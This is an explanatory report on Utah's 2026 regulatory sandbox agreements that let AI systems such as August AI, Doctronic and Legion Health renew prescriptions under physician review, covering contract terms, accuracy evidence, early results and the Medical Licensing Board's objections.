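# Utah's October 2026 healthcare AI agreements: August AI, postpartum care, the health systems and the outside evaluators

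## How Utah relaxes medical rules for AI, and what it announced in October 2026

Utah lets companies test AI products on the public under temporary contracts, each of which relaxes a named state rule. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), part of the state's Department of Commerce, runs the programme, and most of the contracts so far concern health care. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, presented the newest contracts at a news conference on 5 October 2026, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

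Utah announced five agreements in October 2026. Three are pilots, meaning supervised trials with real patients, run by August AI, Expect Fitness and Nolla Health. The other two set terms for pilots that two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, may propose later. In the same announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce named health care as a new branch of the state's Pro-Human AI Initiative and presented partnerships with outside evaluators, which test or audit AI products independently of their makers.

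The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed all five agreements in the weeks before the news conference. The table follows the Office's public record, *Authorized AI Pilots*, as it stood in mid-October 2026.

| Party | Task | Signed | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| August AI | Renewing medicines a patient already takes | 2 October 2026 | Not yet started |
| Expect Fitness | Drafting exercise and care plans for pelvic floor physical therapy | 2 October 2026 | Not yet started |
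| Nolla Health | Prescribing creams and gels for mild to moderate acne | 22 September 2026 | 5 October 2026 to 5 October 2027 |
| University of Utah Health | None yet; standing terms for future pilots | 10 September 2026 | Open-ended; 12 months for each pilot, with up to two extensions |
| Intermountain Health | None yet; standing terms for future pilots | September 2026 | Open-ended; 12 months for each pilot, with up to two extensions |

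Only Nolla Health's pilot was under way by the middle of the month. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, described the Expect Fitness task as postpartum physical therapy. That is the usual shorthand, but the pilot also includes adult women with urinary incontinence or pelvic pain.

Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the three pilots could ultimately deliver care plans and medicines without human review. But all three begin with prior review, in which a clinician checks each AI output before it takes effect. With the Office's written approval, some or all of the output can later move to sampled review, in which a clinician checks only a portion, usually after it has taken effect.

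### Renewals, first prescriptions and care pathways

A renewal is new authorisation to continue a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. For example, someone who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for two years needs a renewal when the bottle is nearly empty. The state's pages usually call this a "refill". A first prescription starts a medicine the patient is not yet taking, such as a prescription cream for spots on the chin. The difference matters for safety because a first prescription needs a new diagnosis, while a renewal relies on one that a clinician has already made.

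The Office sorts its current medical pilots by this distinction in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In a renewal pilot, the AI may only continue existing prescriptions. August AI's pilot is of this kind, as are two earlier ones from the companies Doctronic and Legion Health. A user of August AI's app could get another 90 days of a long-standing medicine, but a user who wanted a higher dose would have to see a clinician. Each renewal pilot has a formulary, a list of the medicines the AI may handle. These lists range from roughly 20 to 200 medicines and include no controlled substances.

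In a care pathway pilot, the AI assesses a patient and starts treatment for a narrow set of conditions. Nolla Health and Expect Fitness run the first two. On Expect Fitness's platform, for example, a woman who leaks urine when she coughs would fill in standard questionnaires, and the system would score her answers and draft an exercise plan. The Office says it scrutinises these pilots more heavily because starting treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing it.

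### Why an AI system needs permission

State law allows only people with a licence to diagnose and prescribe, and software has no licence. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing (the Division) licenses health professionals and can act against anyone who does their work without a licence. The first legal concern the law firm Dinsmore lists about Doctronic's pilot, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, is that a system that makes clinical judgments and prescribes medicine is arguably practising medicine. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare, for *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, that the legal lines around who does what in medicine are "kind of sacred". He added that the Department of Commerce routinely draws and redraws those lines.

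Under the October agreements, the Division promises in each of the three pilots not to bring an enforcement action for unlicensed or unprofessional conduct, or under the state's telehealth requirements, as long as the AI system works within the agreed protocol. The agreements do not license the AI. Nolla Health's agreement extends the promise to physicians who rely on its system. Expect Fitness's agreement goes a little further and treats the platform as meeting the rule that a physical therapist must manage each patient's care.

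Earlier agreements relaxed the rules in other ways. ElizaChat, an app that holds supportive conversations with school students, got only a grace period. If the app strayed into therapy, the company had 30 days to fix the problem before the Division would enforce the licensing law. Dentacor, which brings dental hygienists to shelters and recovery programmes, could work without a supervising dentist for three specified conditions, as long as the hygienist's conclusion matched that of an AI tool for reading X-rays. Both agreements have since expired.

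### From application to signature

The programme's legal name is the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, but the Office and nearly everyone else call it the sandbox. Its legal basis is the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which lawmakers amended in 2026. Sections 13-72-401 to 13-72-403 of the Utah Code govern its main contract, the regulatory mitigation agreement. The Act defines this as one that lets a participant use an AI technology "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". The agreement can also set a period for curing violations before penalties apply, reduce civil fines, or impose reporting duties and safeguards.

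Anyone who uses AI in Utah, or wants to, may apply. Under section 402 the applicant has to demonstrate five things:

- the technical expertise to develop and use, or supervise, the technology responsibly;
- enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
- potential substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the identified risks of relaxing enforcement;
- an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks;
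- a test whose scale, scope and duration fit the risk.

As the Legislature wrote it, the third condition requires only that the benefits may outweigh the risks. The Office describes a stricter test in its public account, *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, which says a company must satisfy the Office that the likely benefits do outweigh the risks.

The Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists eight steps for an application. After an informal conversation, the company submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and meets the Office to discuss it. It then writes an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, covering the product's clinical scope, technical basis and plan for managing risk. The Office reviews this internally, sends it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, and discusses their findings with the company at a second meeting. The company then demonstrates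 the product, which the Office may try to break ("red-teaming"), and presents its privacy policy, customer terms and insurance. In the last two steps, the Office and the company negotiate the contract and sign it.

The Office generally lets a company apply with concrete commitments to build some features and protections later, where it thinks that appropriate. The Office says it is less willing to proceed with a test the more harm a wrong answer could cause and the harder that harm would be to undo.

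The Office cannot grant relief alone. Section 401 requires the head of the relevant agency to enter into the agreement too, and for medical care that agency is usually the Division. The Division's agreement is also needed in practice, because these pilots suspend a power that belongs to the Division, and only the Division can promise not to use it. The state's Medical Licensing Board is not a party to the contracts, but its AI working group comments on proposals, and the Board has raised concerns with the Office about supervision of the prescribing pilots.

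### What the contract contains and how it ends

Every agreement must specify the limits on the product's use (how many users, of what kind, and where), the safeguards, the relief granted, what the company must disclose to consumers, and what it must report so that the Office can audit it. The medical agreements also define when the AI must escalate, which means stopping and handing the case to a human clinician.

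The agreements share a common form. The contract with Doctronic, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published in 2026, names the three parties (the Office, the company and the Division), then sets the contract period and cites the Office's legal authority. Two schedules normally follow the main body. Schedule A specifies which rules the state is relaxing and how. Schedule B reproduces the company's extended proposal, with confidential material removed, so that the public can read what the company agreed to do.

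Section 403 limits the first demonstration period, the time during which the relief is in force, to 12 months. A company can request another 12 months at least 30 days before the current period ends, and the Office may grant two such extensions, for a maximum of three years. The first period need not start when the agreement is signed, which is why August AI and Expect Fitness had signed agreements in mid-October but their periods had not begun. Legion Health's period had not begun either, although it had signed in March.

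During a pilot, the company sends the Office data every month and meets with the Office to review the data. The Office also expects a quarterly report, with a version for the public. By the end of the eleventh month, the company must submit another report on the pilot's safety and benefits, which it can use to argue for an extension or a change in the law. Extension requests are due at about the same time, so a decision on a second year will normally be based on eleven months of experience or less.

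The Office can also cancel an agreement at any time without cause, and the company cannot claim a right to remain in the programme. A company that breaks the law or the contract faces immediate removal and the usual civil and criminal penalties. Any law or right that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify stays in force, including patients' right to sue.

Under Section 401, taking part in the programme "does not constitute an endorsement or approval from the state". A patient who reads that Utah has "approved" a medical AI should take that to mean the state has agreed to a test on stated conditions.

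### What the state wants to learn

The Office says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating and what the new version should contain. It cannot rewrite a rule itself, since that takes the Legislature or an agency's formal rulemaking. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) similarly describes companies testing products under customised oversight while officials study where the state might need more regulation. Boyd described the approach more loosely in Deseret News (2026), saying the Legislature lets the Office "temporarily relax laws and kind of let the business community experiment", within limits the Office is comfortable with.

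The Act directs the programme to research the risks and benefits of AI and to evaluate regulation, but also to encourage responsible deployment. The Office tells applicants that the sandbox exists to clear regulatory hurdles. The same body therefore both promotes and judges the pilots, which creates some tension. The Division's signature, the published contracts and an annual report to a legislative committee partly offset this, and the outside evaluators could offset it further if their work proves independent in practice.

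According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Boyd is interested in next using AI for work routine enough for it to do safely, such as diagnosing pink eye and urinary tract infections. Both would be care pathways rather than renewals.

Under Governor Spencer Cox's broader "pro-human" policy, AI should be "human-guided and human-enhancing", as the Utah Department of Commerce put it in *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026). On 6 October, the day after the news conference, Cox signed an executive order applying that approach to state agencies' own use of AI, KSL reported in *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government*.

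The sandbox law is temporary. Lawmakers moved the Act's automatic repeal from May 2025 to July 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025), and the sections on eligibility and extensions expire on 1 July 2027 (Utah Legislature, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments*, 2026). Nolla Health's first year runs three months past that date, and a full year for August AI or Expect Fitness would run later still. Lawmakers will have to decide in their 2027 session whether the programme continues. They may also consider a draft bill that the Office posted in November 2026. It would require a regulatory mitigation agreement for any clinical AI that acts without a clinician's meaningful prior review (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026).

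## Doctronic and Legion Health: the earlier renewal pilots

Doctronic's pilot was the first in Utah to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions, and the two renewal pilots that followed share its basic design. The company has run an online health assistant since September 2023 and sells video visits with physicians for $39. It signed its agreement with the Office and the Division in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

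### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out each step a patient goes through. All three parties signed it, despite the word "draft" in its title.

A patient who is running low on blood pressure tablets and has no refills left starts by opening a free Doctronic account. She acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with generative AI, proves her identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the medicine and dose from the photograph and checks that the name on the label is hers. If it cannot, it turns her away and gives her an address for technical support. Otherwise, it queries Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts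 shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a Utah-licensed clinician.

The system then asks her what the medicine is for, how she takes it and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in her health, symptoms that could come from the drug or the illness, and whether she has had the lab tests her treatment calls for. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It is not allowed to change the dose. After a limited number of renewals, which varies by medicine, she must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

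The system must escalate if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests that the medicine is causing a problem. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist sees a label marking the renewal as AI-generated. According to Dinsmore, the patient pays $4 per renewal.

### Which medicines it covers

The signed formulary has 192 entries, though the Office and the press usually say about 190. Most are common medicines for long-term conditions, such as statins, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and diabetes tablets. Some, such as ibuprofen and vitamin D, are also sold without a prescription. A few, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the steroid prednisone, carry more serious risks.

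Besides controlled substances, the formulary excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists also had several riskier medicines removed before launch. The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is less strict than it sounds. The formulary includes metformin, although in the same memorandum the Office gives kidney tests for patients on metformin as an example of information that could improve a renewal decision.

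The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed two more medicines, flecainide and butalbital. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms, and the Office proposed removing it in May 2026 after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about drugs of that kind. The Office lists the removal of butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, without giving a reason.

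### When a physician must check: the 250 threshold

The contract has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and a physician reviews every one afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

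Published summaries disagree about how many renewals physicians must review. Dinsmore wrote that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. HLTH (2026) gave the threshold as the first 250 refills in total, also followed by 10% sampling. Both differ from the signed text, which set the original threshold at 250 patients across all medicines and required a physician to review every renewal for the next 1,000. Neither summary mentions that second round of full review.

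The Office later changed the rule, and the new version resembles Dinsmore's. Each medication group now moves to the second phase separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions within that group. Under the old rule, prior review of blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients, even if most of them took statins and blood pressure tablets and the physicians had reviewed hardly any blood thinner prescriptions. The signed formulary has nine classes of medicine. If the Office uses those classes as its groups, moving the whole list to the second phase would take at least 2,250 prescriptions. Groups that patients rarely request would stay under prior review longest.

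Even after 250 reviews, a group moves forward only if the Office approves the change, and 250 is a small number for detecting rare errors. The contract requires Doctronic to track several measures, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it sets no minimum rate of agreement.

### What the 99% figure measures

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, and Deseret News and others repeated the figure when the pilot became public. The figure comes from a study the company attached to its proposal. Doctronic's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, are among the study's authors.

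The researchers compared the AI's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed. The researchers found no clinical hallucinations, meaning invented medical content.

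This is weak evidence for renewals. People usually go to urgent care with a new complaint, such as a cough or a rash, and the clinician has to work out what is wrong. A renewal instead requires deciding whether a medicine someone has taken for years is still right for them. The study also measured agreement, not whether patients did well on either plan. And since the plans aligned far more often than the diagnoses did, many different diagnoses must have led to similar treatment. That may be true of minor illnesses, which are often treated with rest and fluids, but it is little evidence that the AI would notice when a patient's kidneys can no longer handle a drug. Even so, Medical Economics (2026) reported that Utah officials said the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead.

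### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published more relevant figures from the pilot's first five months, all from the phase in which physicians check every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new lab work. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the other 9%. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

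Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72, and the first physician was ready to approve roughly 66 of those. In the other six or seven cases, which prior review is meant to catch, the physician wanted to know more before renewing the prescription.

The state also reported that a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had not approved, and that at least one of the two found the decision appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Some of the 9% therefore probably reflects ordinary disagreement between doctors. But because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, which makes 91% the safer number to quote.

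The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The Office has started an independent review. In a June letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that a tool is safe to work unsupervised. It wanted evaluators to check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, and warned of "automation bias", clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If Doctronic's reviewers have that tendency, even the 91% figure is too high.

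Doctronic and the state also view the overcautious escalations differently. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. TechTarget reported that the Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Tuning would also change the system being tested, so earlier agreement rates might no longer apply.

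The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave an earlier account of safety in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after launch. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its system and its clinicians above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to break the system found potential weaknesses, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

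It had no robust evidence of benefit at that point, because the pilot would not measure most outcomes until later phases. Pavelle argues for the product by citing 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States from people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and says about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Nobody has yet shown how much a $4 renewal reduces that difficulty, or whether Doctronic's users would otherwise have gone without their medicines.

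### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the Office to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmarking results with the state medical board.

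Their main argument was that each renewal "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

The Office and the Division refused the next day. Boyd and the Division's director, Mark Steinagel, replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the Office could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also objected to the board's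 procedure, saying that under Utah's open meetings law such a recommendation may come only from a public meeting.

That answered the immediate worry, but only for the first phase. For the later phases, Boyd and Steinagel relied mainly on the AI's assessment, which covers side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the medicine still works. The board had listed almost the same checks, so the disagreement is over whether an AI interview counts as the reassessment that a renewal needs. The board has a point about doses. The AI cannot adjust them, so a patient who feels well on a slightly wrong dose could pass the interview and keep taking it until the next required visit.

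Others took the board's side. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the Office in support of the board's letter in May. The American College of Physicians did not ask for a suspension, but urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

In their reply, Boyd and Steinagel had invited the board to review pilot data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists. The board discussed working together on 18 June, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). A representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national body for such boards, told members that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician and does not cover autonomous use. One member, the physician assistant James Sutton, said the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should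 we do this". Jonathan Olsen, a physician on the board, suggested a working group, and Division staff asked for volunteers.

Boyd later told Fierce Healthcare that the joint group was in place. The group can comment on new proposals, which addresses the board's complaint about being left out, but it can't veto them, and the board itself only advises the Division.

### The missing health record

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed another criticism, that Doctronic decides without the patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which medicines pharmacies dispensed, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, or a hospital doctor's note explaining why a drug should be stopped. The Office conceded that such information matters most in managing long-term illness, which is the use the pilot targets.

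It considered requiring every patient either to share a record or to have a free telehealth visit, and decided against it. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and record the reason when they decline. The Office gave these arguments:

- Ordinary renewals often happen with little information. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and covering clinicians often work through queues of requests with limited individual review.
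- A strict rule would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate, and they may be the ones the pilot helps most.
- The formulary already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, and a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase.

The comparison with ordinary practice is partly fair, but the Office itself called it "not a complete defense". A pharmacist at least talks to the patient and may remember them. The argument from physician review is weaker still, because it stops applying once a medication group leaves the first phase. At that point, the case for requiring a record will be stronger than it was in May.

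The Office also proposed extra checks for some of the riskier medicines. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and new use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and would send any "yes" to a physician. Patients would get 30 days' supply at first, see a physician at around day 90, and need current laboratory results on file. Long-term prednisone and the diuretic chlorthalidone would require their own visits. If Doctronic follows these rules, it will provide much of the reassessment the board asked for, at least for the medicines covered. But the Office's public list of contract changes includes only the new threshold and the two deleted medicines, so it is unclear whether the other proposals are binding.

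### Mello's assessment

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, examined the pilot in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about how far Doctronic is accountable if an AI prescribing error injures a patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but the Office later found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and proposed deleting the clause. Mello's concern was well founded, because a patient reading those terms could have concluded that a claim was hopeless.

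Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI system after approval without the scrutiny applied to the original. She wrote that if the pilot is a first step toward something larger, someone must be firmly in control of what follows.

Under the contract, the Office's director can amend Doctronic's protocol in writing after consulting the Division, and doesn't have to repeat the original outside review. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add medicines once the system proves safe, and mentioned GLP-1s, the class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes Ozempic. But every change the Office has listed so far has made the pilot stricter.

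### Legion Health's psychiatric pilot

Legion Health signed an agreement in March 2026 for a much narrower pilot, which TechRepublic covered in April in *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Its AI may renew only non-controlled maintenance medicines for mental health, such as SSRI antidepressants. It may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, which are sedatives such as Valium. The Utah Department of Commerce justified the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health care, which it says leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access.

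Doctronic's formulary already includes common SSRIs such as sertraline and fluoxetine. Legion's agreement adds stricter rules for patients taking such drugs. The AI must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a human. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and a patient may have received that diagnosis since the original prescription.

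Legion's agreement also sets the minimum agreement rates that Doctronic's lacks.

| Stage | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews every renewal before it goes out | First 250 patients; no minimum agreement rate | First 250 requests; agreement above 98% |
| Physician reviews every renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients; no minimum agreement rate | Next 1,000 requests; agreement above 99% |
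| Physician reviews a sample | 5% to 10% each month | Random sample each month |

Neither the 91% nor the more generous 97% from Doctronic's early results would have met Legion's first standard. The two pilots cover different medicines, so agreement may be easier to reach in Legion's. But the comparison shows how much it matters whether a contract sets a numerical standard.

### Where the two pilots stand

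Doctronic was still in the first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported on it seven months after the pilot began. A physician was approving every renewal, so the AI had not yet renewed a prescription on its own, which is what made the pilot famous.

It is unclear whether Doctronic's agreement is still in force. The last signature on the contract is dated 24 October 2025, and its 12-month term ended in October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had to decide on any extension before the term ended. In its public answers about the pilot, the Office calls any continuation "a decision this office has to make" and reports neither an extension nor a closure.

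Legion Health had no results to report by mid-October 2026, because its pilot had yet to start.

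## August AI: renewing existing prescriptions

August AI signed Utah's third agreement on AI prescription renewals on 2 October 2026, about seven months after Legion Health and almost a year after Doctronic. The company is based in India and makes a chatbot called August, which people use to ask about symptoms, lab reports and medicines. August's new role in Utah would be to judge whether a patient can safely continue a prescription.

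### What August did before Utah

Anuruddh Mishra founded the company in 2022. It raised $3 million in October 2025 from the investment firm Accel and from Claypond Capital, Ranjan Pai's family office, according to Entrackr (2025). The company planned to spend the money on developing the product, expanding its medical knowledge base and finding customers.

August is a free service that works through WhatsApp. Users can describe their symptoms or ask what a lab report or dosage means. Microsoft supplies the company's cloud servers and language models. On a page promoting its own service, Microsoft reports that August has more than 3.5 million users, up from 500,000 before it moved to those servers.

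August AI's App Store listing, *August, Your 24/7 Health AI*, describes the app as a "wellness companion" whose content is "not medical advice". Authorising a prescription is a medical decision, so the Utah pilot goes well beyond what the listing describes.

### The evidence on accuracy

Three of the company's own staff, Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra, wrote its main published study of accuracy, *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024). The study tested how often August reaches the right diagnosis by questioning a simulated patient. A second AI system played the patient in each of 400 written case descriptions, which came from another team's work and covered 14 medical specialties.

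The simulated patient followed fixed rules. It used everyday language, began with its most distressing symptom, answered only what August asked and stuck to the case description. A patient with chest pain, for example, would not mention that the pain spread to an arm unless August asked.

The researchers then compared August's first and second choices of diagnosis with the known answer. Their scoring was fairly strict. If the answer was a stroke and August suggested a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage that clears by itself, they counted it as a miss. But they gave credit for a diagnosis more specific than the known answer, or for a condition that directly causes it.

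- August's first diagnosis was correct in 327 of the 400 cases (81.8%).
- Its first or second diagnosis was correct in 340 cases (85.0%).
- It chose the right kind of specialist for a referral in 95.8% of cases.
- It asked 16 questions on average, compared with 29 for conventional symptom checkers.

Bhatt and colleagues put the first-diagnosis accuracy of older symptom checkers at 5% to 50%, well below August's. But August's results, like Doctronic's 99% figure, concern new complaints, so they are weak evidence about renewals.

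The simulated patients also never contradicted themselves, while a real patient may forget a second blood pressure tablet or misremember a dose. Catching conflicting information is a large part of a safe renewal, and this study hardly tested it. Doctronic's study did use real telehealth visits.

The researchers acknowledged part of the problem, writing that "extensive real-world health benchmarks will still be required" before a health AI enters clinical use. The results also date from December 2024. If August AI has since switched to newer language models, the 81.8% figure applies to a system it no longer uses, and the current system may well be better.

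Microsoft also reports that August scored 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the exam for doctors seeking a US licence. August AI's own researchers give a good reason to discount such scores, which is that multiple-choice questions let a model pick out the right answer instead of working it out, and don't test whether it can question a patient. The researchers also cite August's 1.5 million users at the time as validating its quality, but a large audience shows only that people find the service useful.

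### What the agreement allows

Prescriptions expire, so even a patient whose treatment never changes eventually needs someone to authorise a renewal. The Utah Board of Pharmacy's *August 2026 Utah State Newsletter* (2026) traces the rules to 1985, when Utah's Pharmacy Practice Act gave the prescriber authority over whether and when a pharmacist could refill a medicine. In 1996 lawmakers made refills of non-controlled medicines valid for up to one year from the original prescription.

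August AI's software can renew existing prescriptions because the Division has promised not to enforce its licensing rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes terms that apply to all three renewal pilots. Each company's signed agreement, linked from the Office's public list of pilots, adds a formulary and benchmarks for that company.

| Subject | Common to all three renewal pilots | Set in each agreement |
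|---|---|---|
| Patients | Stable patients with an existing prescription | Further exclusions |
| Medicines | Common medicines for long-term conditions and mental health; no controlled substances | The formulary, from roughly 20 to 200 medicines |
| Renewals before a visit | A limited number for each medicine, then an in-person or telehealth visit with a Utah-licensed clinician | The exact limit |
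| First phase | A physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist | The benchmarks for moving on |
| Reporting | A monthly report to the Office | The measures it must include |

The pilots exclude new medicines, dose changes and changes in how often a patient takes a medicine. They also exclude emergency care, patients whose condition is unstable and higher-risk groups who need continuous monitoring. The Office is less clear about whose prescriptions count, referring to a "licensed physician" in one place and a "licensed clinician" in another. The difference would matter to someone whose nurse practitioner wrote the original prescription.

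As in Doctronic's pilot, patients must first verify their identity and their prescription. Verifying the prescription also gives August AI the original prescriber's details, which it can pass to a pharmacist on request.

The triggers for escalation are mostly the same as in Doctronic's contract. The Office also lists a mismatch in the patient's identity or record and any sign that a condition is getting worse. Patients can ask for a human without giving a reason. August AI must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional it employs, so they can escalate a renewal themselves. The Office says it designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible.

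The Office wants companies to treat an escalation as a sign that the system is working, and says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. That may be true of the contract terms, but the company still has to pay for the physician's time that each escalation takes. August AI will therefore have the same commercial reason as Doctronic to want fewer escalations.

The monthly reports should show whether the rate is falling. According to Healthesystems, Doctronic's reports must cover how many renewals patients requested, how many the AI accepted or refused, and what the supervising physician decided. August AI's agreement has its own list of measures. The Office says it verifies the key figures itself, starting with safety. The reports cover the system's performance and contain no identifiable patient records.

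The shared terms do not include price. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and August's existing chatbot is free, but neither price reliably indicates what a Utah patient would pay August AI.

### How August AI could leave prior review

The Office describes two phases for all the renewal pilots. In the first, every renewal requires prior review. In the second, the AI may send renewals directly to the pharmacist.

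August AI could propose its own benchmarks for moving between the two, but the Office and the Division, advised by clinical reviewers, had to approve them before signing. Even when August AI meets the benchmarks, the Office must approve the move.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a company that misses a benchmark can't advance to the next phase, and its timeline isn't extended. If August AI missed a benchmark in the first phase, a physician would still have to check every renewal before it is issued, while the 12-month demonstration period continued to run. If it kept falling short, it could spend the whole pilot under this review.

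The Office says the benchmark is ordinarily a numerical rate of agreement between the AI tool and the clinicians checking it. Legion Health's agreement sets such a rate, but Doctronic's original contract did not. Both contracts also split the second phase into full review followed by sampled review, which the Office's summary doesn't mention. Each agreement sets its own thresholds, so neither company's apply to August AI.

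The Office also publishes a 95% agreement rate for the care pathway pilots, and it requires two physicians to approve each prescription in those pilots.

### Two requests from one patient

Ruth, an invented patient, is 61 and has taken 10 mg of lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, daily for three years. This example assumes that August AI's formulary includes lisinopril. The questions are illustrative and modelled on the interview in Doctronic's pilot.

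1. Ruth has a week of tablets left and no refills. She opens August and sees a notice that she is dealing with AI.
2. She proves her identity and shows that she has an existing prescription.
3. The AI asks how she has been. She has had no dizziness, cough or swelling, has started no new medicines, and had her kidney function tested in the spring.
4. The AI recommends another 90 days at the same dose.
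5. A physician working with August AI reads the recommendation and approves it.
6. The pharmacist receives the prescription under a physician's name and fills it, or contacts the company if something looks wrong.

In the second phase, step 5 disappears. The prescription still carries a physician's name, but the pharmacist becomes the first person to see it.

Three months later, Ruth asks for another renewal. A hospital doctor has recently put her on a diuretic, a medicine that makes the body shed water, and she now feels faint when she stands up. The two medicines together may be lowering her blood pressure too far. Because her symptoms suggest a problem with her treatment, the AI has to stop and a physician must take over. The AI cannot halve the dose or tell her to take the tablet every other day. The physician might order a blood test, lower the dose or call the hospital.

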